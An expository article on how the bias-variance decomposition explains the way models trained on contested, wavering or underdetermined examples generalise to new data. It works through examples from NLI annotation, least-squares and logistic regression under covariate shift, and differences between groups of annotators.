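# The bias-variance trade-off as an account of how models trained on ambiguous examples generalise to new data

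## What ambiguous examples are, and how prediction error divides into bias, variance and noise

The bias-variance decomposition is a formula from statistics that splits a trained model's expected error on a new input into noise, bias and variance. Noise is error that no model could remove. Bias comes from predictions that are wrong on average, and variance comes from predictions that change from one training run to the next. Machine-learning researchers have used the formula since the early 1990s to reason about generalisation, meaning how well a model does on inputs it did not train on. The formula is a natural fit for training data in which some examples have no settled answer.

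Natural language inference has many such examples. In this task a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). One premise in SNLI, a widely used dataset, describes someone at sunrise who "is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them". The hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Three of the five original annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the dataset records entailment. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, gave the same pair to 100 new annotators, and 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. The single recorded answer is called a *hard label*, and the shares of votes for each answer form a *soft label*, which for the new annotators is half entailment and half neutral.

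It is unclear whether a model benefits from training on this pair. The recorded label is close to a coin toss, so a model that learns it with confidence is mostly fitting the chance selection of five annotators. But the pair also lies near the boundary between "gliding" and "falling", and a model trained only on obvious cases gets no information about that region. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) sorts existing methods into those that resolve disagreement, by majority vote or by deleting low-agreement examples, and those that train on the disagreement itself. It notes that training only on high-agreement examples can give worse results. The question is harder to answer when the test data differ from the training data, because a learned pattern that is harmless on familiar inputs can cause errors on unfamiliar ones.

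### Three things that go by the name "ambiguous"

An example is *contested* if competent annotators give it different labels. Annotators split between two labels on the parachute pair, and among three on some other pairs. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) lists a pair whose premise is that tourist information offices can be very helpful and whose hypothesis is that some of them are very unhelpful. Of 100 annotators, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction.

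The word "competent" excludes carelessness, which Plank treats as error, separate from real variation in judgement. Nie and colleagues screened their annotators with questions on which nearly everyone agrees, and about 40% of candidates for the inference task failed. They also gave 200 pairs from each of their sets to a second panel. On the SNLI pairs, the two panels' vote shares were about 0.06 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, while the closest language model they tested was 0.22 away from the human shares. Such splits are therefore fairly stable. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, had already found that disagreement often persists as researchers collect more ratings and vary the context raters see.

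The frequency of contested examples is harder to estimate. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, so their data overstate it. In a pilot, they found some disagreement even on 100 SNLI pairs with unanimous original labels. The average entropy of the votes (a measure of spread that is 0 when everyone agrees) was 0.31 for these pairs, against 0.80 for the pairs they had selected from SNLI. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) also reports that annotators disagreed, and gave legitimate reasons, on 12 unanimous items meant as attention checks. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) lists ambiguity in the item, plausible differences in interpretation and factors particular to the annotator as causes of disagreement. Choi tested one possible cause,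 logical words such as "not", "every" and "most", and found that they explain only a few percent of the variation between items.

A *wavering* example is one on which a model's probability for the recorded label fluctuates during training. The term "ambiguous" for these comes from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, who plot every training example on a "data map". Suppose training makes n passes through the data (epochs), and let pₑ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label after epoch e. The map has two coordinates:

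confidence: μ = (1/n) Σₑ pₑ

variability: σ = √[ (1/n) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)² ]

An example is "ambiguous" in their sense if it has high variability. In one such example, from the WinoGrande dataset of pronoun puzzles, a dog runs up to Leslie and away from Lawrence because one of them had soap for its bath. A human reader can easily tell that Lawrence had the soap, but the probability that RoBERTa, the 2019 language model they used, gave to that answer varied widely during training.

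Variability is measured over the course of one training run, so it differs from the variance in the decomposition, which is measured across the finished models from many runs. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that variability is fairly stable across random seeds (a correlation of at least 0.75 on WinoGrande), but they warn that a different model may place the same example in a different region of the map.

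An *underdetermined* example has a clear label that fits two or more rules, and the rules disagree on other inputs. Suppose every photograph labelled "cow" in a training set shows a cow on grass, and no other photograph shows grass. A model can fit all the labels by recognising either cows or grass. The ambiguity depends on the whole training set, since adding one photograph of a cow on a beach would remove it. This condition is usually called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain, and shows that such predictors can behave very differently in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes three models that give the same answers on most training and validation images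 but rely on different visual clues.

An example can have more than one kind of ambiguity, or one kind without another. Swayamdipta and colleagues judge that some of the examples on which their model wavers would be hard for people too. Others have the wrong label. One sentence has Kayla dating many more people than Betty because one of them was in an exclusive relationship, and the dataset wrongly records that person as Kayla. Meanwhile, a sentence that they think has two equally plausible answers is in the "hard-to-learn" region, where the model gives the recorded answer a steadily low probability.

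Papers use "ambiguous" in different senses, which obscures these distinctions. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses "ambiguous labels" for human disagreement, Swayamdipta and colleagues use "ambiguous" for examples on which a model's predictions waver, and the 2020 underspecification paper uses "ambiguity" for the differences between equally good predictors. Plank cites the finding that wavering examples help generalisation as "further evidence that human uncertainty in labeling is beneficial for learning". That follows only if annotators disagree about the wavering examples, and they disagree about only some of them.

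### The decomposition for squared error

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat brought the decomposition into machine learning in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). They derived it in two steps, each of which adds and subtracts an average.

Let x be a fixed test input and y its answer, coded as a number and possibly random. Let f(x; D) be the prediction at x of a model trained on a dataset D. The average answer at x is r(x) = E[y | x]. If 1 stands for entailment and 0 for neutral, the parachute pair has r(x) = 0.5. Geman and colleagues show that r(x) is the best possible prediction under squared error, and "the correct prediction" in the formula means r(x).

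Hold the training set fixed for now and write the error as

y − f = (y − r) + (r − f).

Square both sides and average over y:

E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − r)²] + (r − f)² + 2(r − f) · E[y − r].

The last term is zero because r is the average of y. The remaining terms are the spread of the answers around their mean, which doesn't depend on the model, and the squared distance between the model's prediction and the correct one.

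Now let the training set vary. Write f̄(x) for the average of f(x; D) over all the training sets that might have occurred, and split the model's distance from the correct prediction:

f − r = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − r).

Squaring and averaging over D again produces a cross term, and it is zero because f − f̄ averages to zero. Putting the steps together:

**expected error = E[(y − r)²] + (f̄ − r)² + E[(f − f̄)²]**

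The terms, in order, are irreducible noise, squared bias and variance.

As an invented example, suppose half of all training runs give the parachute pair a 0.9 probability of entailment and the other half give it 0.3. The average prediction is 0.6 and the true probability is 0.5, so the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01. Each run is 0.3 away from the average prediction, so the variance is 0.09. The noise is 0.25 because the two labels are equally likely. These add up to 0.35, which is also the average of the two groups' expected errors, 0.41 and 0.29. Most of the error is noise, as is typical of evenly contested test inputs, and even a perfect model would have an expected error of 0.25.

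Two choices are hiding in the notation, and they matter a great deal when studies report that "variance went down".

The split between bias and variance depends partly on what the average runs over. Geman and colleagues average over training sets of a fixed size from the same source. In one of their examples the inputs stay fixed and only the answers are redrawn, which for contested data would mean asking new annotators about the same sentences. Researchers who work with neural networks often keep the data and change only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The formula is valid for each of these choices. But with new seeds on one fixed dataset, any mistake that dataset induces in every run counts as bias, whereas redrawing the data would move part of it into variance.

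The other choice is what to count as the correct prediction. A model that outputs 0.5 for the parachute pair has zero bias when measured against the vote shares, but a squared bias of 0.25 and zero noise when measured against the recorded hard label, entailment.

In the derivation, the cross term over y vanishes only if the test-time answer is independent of the training set given x. Wolpert (1997), in *On Bias Plus Variance*, shows that when the target isn't held fixed, the error includes an extra term, a covariance between the learning algorithm and the distribution of possible targets. Wolpert therefore writes of a "bias-variance-covariance trade-off".

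### The version for predicted probabilities

Classifiers and language models output probabilities, and their usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed answer. Squared error doesn't fit this case directly. In 1998 Heskes, in *Bias-variance decompositions for likelihood-based estimators*, derived a counterpart. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

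K(q, p) = Σ q(y) log [ q(y) / p(y) ],

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. The divergence is 0 when the distributions q and p are identical and grows as p puts little probability on answers that q makes likely. Here q is the true distribution of answers at x, such as the vote shares over a very large pool of annotators, and p is the distribution that one trained model predicts. The decomposition is

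**expected cross-entropy = −Σ q(y) log q(y) + K(q, p̄) + E[K(p̄, p)]**

As before, E is the expectation over training runs. The noise term is the entropy of q, so it is zero for an input with one certain answer and largest when all answers are equally likely. Bias is the divergence between the true distribution q and the average model p̄. Variance is the average divergence between p̄ and the individual models.

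The average model is the unfamiliar part. It is a normalised geometric mean,

p̄(y) = (1/Z) exp( E[log p(y)] ),

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Heskes chose it because it is the distribution with the smallest average divergence to the individual models, which is also what the ordinary mean does for squared error. With two possible answers it amounts to averaging the log-odds. An ordinary mean would leave a variance term that depends on the true answers. The geometric mean has an odd property too: if a single run gives an answer probability zero, so does the average.

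In the invented parachute example, the average model now gives entailment a probability of 0.66, compared with 0.60 under the ordinary mean. In natural logarithms, the noise is 0.693, the bias 0.056 and the variance 0.243. They add up to 0.992, the average cross-entropy of the two runs. As under squared error, noise is the largest term and bias the smallest, but the proportions differ.

*Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of target matters. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network trains on the soft labels that a "teacher" network produces, so the paper averages over the choice of teacher as well as the training data. It treats the hard label as the truth. A hard label has zero entropy, so a student that learns to spread its probability across classes moves away from the target and counts as more biased. If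 q were the vote shares instead, the same spreading could count as less biased.

Few losses divide cleanly into bias, variance and noise. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) covers a family of losses that includes squared error and cross-entropy. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that, among continuous losses that are zero only for an exact match, only this family and simple transformations of it have a clean decomposition. Accuracy, the score that most experiments report, is outside the family. Suppose the right answer is neutral and every run predicts entailment, so the error rate is 100%. If only 60% of runs predict entailment and the others predict neutral, the runs disagree more, but the error rate falls to 60%. Under squared error, more variation can't lower the error if the average prediction stays the same. A change in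 accuracy on new data is therefore weaker evidence about bias and variance than it seems.

### An identity and a trade-off

The argument so far is algebra, so no experiment could refute it. Bias, variance and noise add up to the expected error for any model and any training data, provided that the loss is of a suitable kind and that the loss, the target and what the average is taken over are all fixed.

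The bias-variance *trade-off* is the separate claim that changes which lower one term tend to raise the other. Geman and colleagues illustrate it with nearest-neighbour prediction, which predicts the answer for a new input by averaging the answers to the k most similar training examples. With k = 1, the prediction copies a single recorded answer, so it has little bias but changes whenever that answer does. When k is the size of the whole training set, the prediction is the overall average for every input, so it varies little between training sets but is badly biased wherever the true answer is far from that average. The best k is usually in between. Geman and colleagues expected neural networks to behave similarly, with bias falling and variance rising as hidden units are added.

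But this doesn't follow from the derivation. Both terms can fall together, as they do when a good method gets more and more data. Geman and colleagues wrote only that there is "often" a trade-off. Their experiments on artificial data showed one, but those on handwritten digits gave what they called a "somewhat more complex picture". Heskes likewise wrote in the 1998 paper that more degrees of freedom "usually" mean less bias and more variance. Experiments on much larger networks have since cast serious doubt on the claim, including cases of double descent, where test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows.

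*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) proves that under the KL decomposition for predicted probabilities, the ratio of bias to variance can take any positive value. This holds even for collections of models whose average is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often each answer occurs. In the paper's construction, the expected bias stays at log 2 while the variance can shrink towards zero.

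Some work on ambiguous data nonetheless treats the identity as if it implied a trade-off. Zhou and colleagues write that "we cannot minimize bias and variance together", and they assume that soft labels lower variance, supporting this with indirect evidence such as better calibration. The assumption may well be right, but confirming it requires measuring the variance. Even if soft labels do reduce variance, the algebra alone doesn't show that they must add bias.

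### Unfamiliar test data

Test data are *in-distribution* (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if they come from a different one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) writes the training distribution as p_S(x, y), for source, and the test distribution as p_T(x, y), for target. Each is a joint distribution over inputs x and answers y, so either part can change. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but p(y | x), the distribution of answers for each input, stays the same. For example, some kinds of input may become more common or appear for the first time.

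Studies differ on which of these they mean by OOD. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, OOD refers to covariate shift. Swayamdipta and colleagues count a test set as OOD if it was collected independently of the training set, so the correct answers may change too, which is a real possibility for contested examples. One SNLI premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, with the hypothesis that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 later ones chose neutral. The five may have been an unlucky draw. But if the two groups really judge such sentences differently, the correct prediction for the same text will differ in a test set labelled by the later group, and a model faithful to its training labels will appear biased.

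The decomposition applies in either situation because it is derived for a single input x, which need not resemble the training data. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) likewise restates Heskes's formula for one x at a time. The models are still trained on sets drawn from p_S, but the OOD error is the sum of noise, bias and variance averaged over test inputs drawn from p_T. Under covariate shift, the three terms at any given x stay the same, and only how often each x occurs changes.

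However, the new weights may fall on inputs that the training data hardly cover, where neither bias nor variance was visible. Geman and colleagues argued that hard tasks in perception are problems of extrapolation, and that flexible methods give "essentially unpredictable results when asked to extrapolate". Suppose the input is a photograph of a cow on a beach, for which the correct output is 1. If all training runs settle on the grass rule, they output 0, so the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0. If half the runs settle on grass and half on cows, the squared bias and the variance are both 0.25. On photographs from the original source, the error is zero in both cases.

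Repeated runs do not always diverge on unfamiliar data, however. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, reports the standard deviation of scores across runs. It averages 2.6% OOD, not much higher than the 2.0% ID, leaving out two datasets whose OOD scores rest on smaller groups. The scores may have stayed close because the datasets include several training domains and a separate OOD set for choosing between models. The figures also describe overall scores, so two runs with the same score could still be wrong about different inputs.

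## How disagreement over labels becomes error on new data

For a few simple models, statisticians can derive the error on new inputs by hand. The best-known is least squares, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of an input's features and chooses the weights that minimise the total squared error on the training data. It is far simpler than a neural network, but one can trace every step by which a disputed label on one input leads to a wrong prediction on another. In this section, ambiguous examples are those whose labels annotators disagree on, and the theory treats this disagreement as random noise in the recorded label.

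### Noise where the training data are thin

Let xᵢ be the list of features of training example i, and let its recorded answer be yᵢ = xᵢ'β + εᵢ. Here β holds the true weights, xᵢ'β is each feature times its weight, summed, and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Stack the n inputs as the rows of a matrix X. The least-squares estimate is

β̂ = (X'X)⁻¹X'y = β + (X'X)⁻¹X'ε.

The estimate is correct on average, so there is no bias. Its errors have the covariance matrix σ²(X'X)⁻¹, so the prediction x₀'β̂ at a new input x₀ has variance σ² x₀'(X'X)⁻¹x₀. Averaging over the new inputs gives

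**variance on new data = σ² · tr[ (X'X)⁻¹ M ]**

where M = E[x₀x₀'] is the second-moment matrix of the new inputs (the average product of every pair of features) and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, state the same result with the irreducible noise σ² added, which makes it the full expected error.

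If the training inputs and the new inputs spread along the same axes, the trace becomes a sum over those axes. Let sᵢ be the average squared value of the training inputs along axis i, and tᵢ the same quantity for the new inputs. The variance is then (σ²/n) Σ tᵢ/sᵢ. *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (Lei, Hu and Lee, 2021) proves that when the true weights may be large, no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. An axis with s = 0.01 and t = 1 adds a hundred times as much variance as one with s = t = 1. The same thing happens when a line is drawn through two points that nearly touch. Label noise moves the points slightly, which can tilt the line sharply, and the resulting error grows with distance from the points.

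If the training inputs have no spread along some axis, X'X has no inverse and the data do not determine the weight on that axis. This is the linear version of an underdetermined example.

Hou and Zheng (2026), in *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift*, give the version for a model with an intercept. In large samples, the variance is σ²/n times the sum of three terms: 1 for the intercept, the trace for the change in spread, and the squared distance between the old and new means, measured in standard deviations of the training data. If the new data have the same spread as the training data but a mean two standard deviations away, the sum rises from 2 to 6 for a model with one feature, which triples its variance. For a model with a hundred features, whose variance was already high, the sum rises only from 101 to 105.

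Covariate shift can also lower the error. If the new inputs cluster where the training data are dense, M is small and so is the trace. *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers* (2020) finds this effect when two datasets follow the same linear model but have differently distributed inputs. Whether the difference lowers or raises the error depends on the two sample sizes.

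Held-out data from the original source do not reveal the extra variance. Xu and Tibshirani simulated a linear model with 50 features, 100 training examples and 1,000 test inputs. Cross-validation, which estimates error by holding out parts of the training data in turn, predicted the test error well when the training and test features had the same spread, and much worse when the spreads differed. They instead generated artificial answers from the fitted model for both the training and the test inputs, refitted the model on the artificial training answers, and scored it on the artificial test answers. This method tracked the true error better, but it works only if the test inputs would really receive the kind of answers the fitted model generates.

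### A line through the origin

The formula shows when contested examples are worth including. Suppose a model with one feature fits a line through the origin, y = βx, and all the new data lie at x = 3. With a training set of 100 clear examples at x = 1, each with noise variance 0.1, X'X = 100 and the estimated slope has variance 0.1/100 = 0.001. The prediction variance at x = 3 is 3² times as large, or 0.009.

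Now replace 50 of these with contested examples at x = 3, whose noise variance is 0.5. (That would suit a numerical rating, since the variance of a yes-or-no vote never exceeds 0.25.) The noise now differs between examples, so the variance of the slope is

Σ xᵢ²σᵢ² / (Σ xᵢ²)² = (50 × 0.1 + 50 × 9 × 0.5) / 500² = 230 / 250,000.

Multiplying by 9 gives a prediction variance of 0.0083. The predictions are slightly more stable even though the labels for half the data are five times as noisy.

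Ordinary least squares gives every label equal weight, which makes the estimate less precise than it could be when some labels are noisier than others. Weighting each example by 1/σᵢ² instead reduces the variance of the slope to 1 / Σ(xᵢ²/σᵢ²) = 1/1400 and the prediction variance to 0.0064. Each clear example at x = 1 adds 1/0.1 = 10 to that sum, and each contested one at x = 3 adds 9/0.5 = 18.

If the 50 contested examples lie at x = 1 instead, the unweighted prediction variance is 0.027, three times that of the clear set. Deleting them, the usual treatment for low-agreement data, leaves the 50 clear examples and lowers the variance to 0.018. Keeping them and using inverse-noise weighting lowers it further, to 0.015.

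Contested examples help when they lie in the same region as the new data, but least squares gives them no advantage for being contested. Fifty clear examples at x = 3 would reduce the variance to 0.0018, so contested ones are worth using only if clear ones are scarce there. Without weighting, the gain disappears once the noise variance of the contested examples exceeds 0.54, just above the 0.5 assumed here. With inverse-noise weights, the limit is 0.9.

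### When the model has the wrong shape

Suppose the true function is x + 0.1x² rather than the line assumed so far. At x = 1 the average answer is 1.1, so a model trained only there learns a slope of 1.1 on average and predicts 3.3 at x = 3, where the right answer is 3.9. The squared bias is 0.6² = 0.36, which is 40 times the variance of 0.009. Adding clear examples at x = 1 reduces the variance but not the bias.

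When half the data are at x = 3, however noisy, the unweighted slope is 1.28 and the prediction is 3.84, so the squared bias drops to 0.0036. Here the contested examples cut the total of squared bias and variance from 0.369 to 0.012, whereas they improved it by less than a tenth when the truth was a straight line. If the model is wrong in a way that shows only in the unfamiliar region, labels from that region are very useful even when annotators dispute them.

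Inverse-noise weights now make the prediction worse. They give more weight to the clear examples at x = 1, so the slope falls to 1.23, the prediction falls to 3.69 and the squared bias rises to 0.046. This weighting looks like good statistical practice, but it pulls the model towards the familiar region because that is where people agree in this dataset.

Importance weighting is a different idea. It multiplies each training example's loss by

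w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x),

the ratio of how common the input is in the new data to how common it is in the training data. In the example, the clear points at x = 1 receive weight zero, because no new data lie there, and the model uses only the 50 contested points. It predicts 3.9 on average, with variance 0.5/50 = 0.01.

The table shows squared bias plus variance at x = 3 for each approach, leaving out the irreducible noise.

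| Training data and fitting method | Truth is a line | Truth is x + 0.1x² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clear examples at x = 1 | 0.0090 | 0.3690 |
| 50 clear at x = 1 (contested ones deleted) | 0.0180 | 0.3780 |
| 50 clear at x = 1 and 50 contested at x = 3, unweighted | 0.0083 | 0.0119 |
| The same 100, inverse-noise weights | 0.0064 | 0.0523 |
| The same 100, importance weights | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

The three ways of fitting the mixed data rank in opposite orders in the two columns, with importance weighting the worst when the truth is a line and the best when it curves. Importance weighting is also risky when the new region has few examples. With 99 clear examples at x = 1 and a single contested one at x = 3, its prediction would depend on one noisy label and have a variance of 0.5, while the unweighted fit would have a total error of 0.31 even with the curved truth.

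### Whether to weight for the new data

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed importance weighting for models that assign probabilities to answers. Statisticians usually fit these models by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, credit Shimodaira with proving that, in large samples, ordinary maximum likelihood is the most efficient of the weighted versions if the model is *well specified*. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of answers at every input.

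In *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) writes the expected extra loss at an input x from using parameters θ instead of the true parameters θ* as the KL divergence between the two predicted distributions. A KL divergence is never negative, so θ* has the lowest expected loss at every x, and therefore for every mixture of inputs, old or new. Reweighting the inputs changes how noisy the estimate is but not its target.

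Shimodaira's result left open whether some cleverer method could win, and what happens with limited data. Ge and colleagues settle both points up to constants. Their bound uses the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the data pin down each parameter. Write I_S for its value on the training distribution and I_T for its value on the new one. Above a certain sample size, the extra loss of maximum likelihood on the new data is at most a constant times

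tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

with an additional logarithmic factor. They also prove that every method, however it uses the n training examples, must lose at least 1/50 of that expression for some true parameter in the region considered. For least squares with equal noise, the expression has the same trace as the variance formula above.

"Unweighted" here means without importance weights. If the noise varies between examples and its size is known, maximum likelihood already includes the inverse-noise weights, so the theorem is consistent with the left-hand column of the table, where those weights perform best.

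Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameters, while the weighted version converges to the best available ones for the new data. This guarantee requires w(x) to be bounded, so the training data must cover every region where new inputs fall. If all the training examples are at x = 1, weighting them gives no information about x = 3. The proof that weighting is optimal covers only a specially constructed case, so it is weaker than the result for well-specified models.

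Ge and colleagues argue that large models are so expressive that they are approximately well specified. That is plausible as far as bias goes, but in the worked example the extra expressiveness replaces bias with unlimited variance. A model with the features x and x² can represent the curved truth exactly. At x = 1, though, both features equal 1, so the clear examples can't separate their weights, and the prediction at x = 3 could be anything. The theorem doesn't cover this situation because it requires an invertible I_S, which networks with more parameters than examples generally don't have. Removing that requirement is left as future work.

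Lei and colleagues instead reduce variance by accepting some bias in chosen directions. Ridge regression, the standard method, shrinks the weights most along axes where the training data are thin, but under covariate shift the new data may be plentiful along those axes. Lei and colleagues' estimator shrinks most along axes where the new data have little spread, so it loses accuracy mainly where few new inputs lie. It multiplies the estimate along axis i by 1 − λ/√tᵢ (or by zero if that is negative), where tᵢ measures the spread of the new data along that axis and λ sets the overall strength. They construct a case in which its worst-case error is smaller than that of ridge regression by a factor that grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of features. However, ridge regression is optimal with or without shift when error is averaged over true weights drawn from a normal distribution.

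Sometimes a practitioner also knows something about the new answers, such as their mean and variance from census data. Hou and Zheng report that calibrating to these known values improves on ordinary least squares in the settings they study, while importance weighting does not. Their simplest method fits least squares, then shifts and rescales the predictions to match the known mean and variance. When the noise is small relative to the signal, it works nearly as well as the best estimator they consider. A related method, which imposes the known values exactly, does worse than least squares when the noise exceeds a level they derive. Heavy disagreement over labels makes the noise more likely to exceed that level.

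### Yes-or-no answers

With a yes-or-no answer, the usual simple model is logistic regression. For one feature it sets the probability of "yes" to

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − m))),

where m is the decision boundary, at which p = 0.5, and β is the steepness of the curve. The log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], equal β(x − m), so they are linear in x.

Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, derive how much one example contributes to the Fisher information. If p is the probability of a positive label, the example's weight is the squared rate at which p changes with the log-odds, divided by the variance of the label. The rate and the variance both equal p(1 − p), so the weight does too. It is 0.25 for an evenly split example, 0.09 for a 90–10 split and about 0.01 for a 99–1 split. An evenly split example therefore counts about 25 times as much as a 99–1 example.

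Noise still reduces an example's value here, as it does in least squares, because it is in the denominator. But under this model people split evenly on an input because it lies where the answer changes fastest, and the square of that rate is in the numerator. This is why the result looks like the reverse of the least-squares one.

The weight p(1 − p) only partly determines how informative an example is, because estimating the boundary m and the steepness β takes different evidence. An example's information about m is β²p(1 − p), which is largest at an even split. Its information about β is p(1 − p)(x − m)², which is zero at an even split, where x = m. *Logistic regression in three-point designs* (Vågerö and Sundberg, 2004) puts the best points for estimating β alone at p = 0.083 and p = 0.917. Most datasets would treat an example with this 11-to-1 split as clear, and five annotators would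 label it unanimously about 65% of the time.

Researchers in optimal design, who study where to take measurements, agree on how to estimate both parameters together. Atkinson and Woods find that the best design by a standard criterion, the smallest joint uncertainty region for both parameters, places half of the examples at p = 0.176 and half at p = 0.824. As a general guide, they suggest that informative examples have p between 0.15 and 0.85. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the rule for drug doses as bracketing the steep part of the curve rather than giving everyone the dose to which half of patients respond. Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006), in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, point out that no estimate of the slope can be very accurate if the dataset contains only near-ties.

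What this means for new data depends again on where they lie. Suppose that 100 training examples sit at two points on opposite sides of the boundary, 50 at each, with log-odds of −z and +z. In large samples, the variance of the predicted log-odds at a new input with true log-odds z₀ is

[ 1 + (z₀/z)² ] / [ 100 p(1 − p) ].

If the training examples are 60–40 splits, the variance of the predicted log-odds is 0.042 at the boundary and 2.3 at a fairly clear input with z₀ = 3, where 95% of people say yes. If they are 92–8 splits, the variances are 0.14 and 0.34. Training on the heavily contested set therefore gives about a third of the variance at the boundary but about seven times the variance at the clearer input. Accuracy on new data depends mostly on where the model places the boundary, whereas calibrated probabilities also depend on the steepness of the curve. Khuri and colleagues' formula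 for the variance of a predicted probability also includes the squared slope of the curve at the new input, which reduces the effect of log-odds errors where p is near 0 or 1.

Evenly split examples are more useful when there are several features, because the boundary then has a direction as well as a position. Atkinson and Woods consider two equally weighted features that each range from −1 to 1. The best design puts 59% of the examples at two opposite corners where p is exactly 0.5, and the rest at the corners where p is 0.12 and 0.88. The two evenly split corners are as far apart as possible along the boundary, so together they determine its direction.

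A shift along a feature that has no effect on the answer also increases error. Ge and colleagues analyse logistic regression with d features, where the new data move a distance r along such a feature. The factor tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) then grows like d + r². The feature's true weight is zero, but a model trained on noisy answers will usually estimate it as slightly off zero, and the resulting error grows with the distance moved.

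One practical problem with these rules is that the best examples depend on the curve they are meant to reveal. If a designer assumes a steepness of 0.5 and the true value is 2, the chosen inputs are so extreme that nearly everyone agrees on their labels. Atkinson and Woods calculate an efficiency of 5.7% for this design, so it needs about 17 times as many examples to match the best one. Designers therefore usually work in rounds, re-estimating the curve after each batch of labels.

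The other problem is too little disagreement. If every "yes" in the data lies on one side of some point and every "no" on the other, the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep. Vågerö and Sundberg calculate that, with examples at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the chance of this is 12% with 10 examples at each point, 1.5% with 20, and negligible with 50. Majority voting makes such data more common. When five annotators vote on an input with p = 0.9, the majority says yes 99% of the time. The boundary stays where it was, but the recorded labels follow a steeper curve than people's individual answers do. Training on vote shares, the soft labels of the next section, avoids this distortion.

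This assumes that people disagree because an input is close to the boundary. Some disagreement has other causes, such as a badly worded question or a sentence with two readings. A split vote on such an item is weak evidence of where the boundary lies, and the item behaves more like the noisy points at x = 1 in the least-squares example. Both kinds of disagreement can produce a 50% vote share, so we can't tell from vote counts alone which rule applies.

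### When different people judge the new data

The formulas above also assume that each input has the same right answer, or the same distribution of answers, in training and in testing. For contested examples that is doubtful, because the answer depends on who gives it. Let r_S(x) be the average answer of the people who labelled the training data and r_T(x) the average answer of those who judge the new data. The expected error at x is then

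noise + (f̄ − r_T)² + variance.

As training data grows, a well-specified model's variance goes to zero and its average prediction f̄ goes to r_S. This leaves a squared bias of (r_S − r_T)², which more labels from the first group cannot remove.

In the example of the line, suppose that the first group's average rating is x and the new judges' is 1.1x. At x = 3 the model predicts 3.0 on average and the new judges' average rating is 3.3, so the squared bias is 0.09. With 100 clear examples at x = 1 rated by the first group, the squared bias and variance add up to 0.099. With 10,000 they add up to 0.0901. Six ratings at x = 3 from the new judges, each with the high noise variance of 0.5, would give a variance of 0.083 and no bias. This total is lower than any number of clear examples from the first group could give, because adding them does not reduce the squared bias.

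Importance weighting does not help here, because it changes how much each input counts but leaves the labels as they are. Lei and colleagues treat this situation separately as "model shift", and Ge and colleagues leave it to future work. Xu and Tibshirani's error estimate would also miss it, because it generates the test labels from a model of the first group.

Noise can also become bias when different people label the new data. Suppose 90% of group A says yes to an input and 90% of group B says no, with both groups equally represented among the annotators. The overall vote is 50–50, so a model that learns it perfectly predicts 0.5. If the same mixture of annotators labels the new data, the expected squared error is 0.25, all of it irreducible noise. If only group A labels the new data, the error is still 0.25, but 0.09 is noise and 0.16 is squared bias, which a model given each annotator's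 group could remove. So part of what looks like irreducible noise in pooled votes may be a stable difference between people, and its size depends on which groups the annotators come from.

For the SNLI sentence about the woman with headphones, three of the five original annotators (60%) chose entailment, while at most 7% of the later group did. If the five original votes represented their group, a model that reproduced the 60% share would have a squared bias of at least (0.60 − 0.07)² = 0.28, more than the largest possible noise for a yes-or-no answer. But five votes are a tiny sample, so the gap is hard to interpret. If the true share were 7% in both groups, three or more of five annotators would still choose entailment about 0.3% of the time, and selecting examples with three-to-two splits, as Nie and colleagues did, collects such chance results.

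Showing that two groups of annotators really differ requires large samples from both groups on the same inputs, and a measure of how much two samples from a single group differ by chance. For the SNLI pairs, that measure is the distance of about 0.06 between Nie and colleagues' two panels. If two groups' label shares differ by much more than this on the same sentences, the groups probably disagree about the answers, and a model trained on one group's labels will be biased by that difference when the other group judges it.

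## Training on the full spread of votes instead of one label

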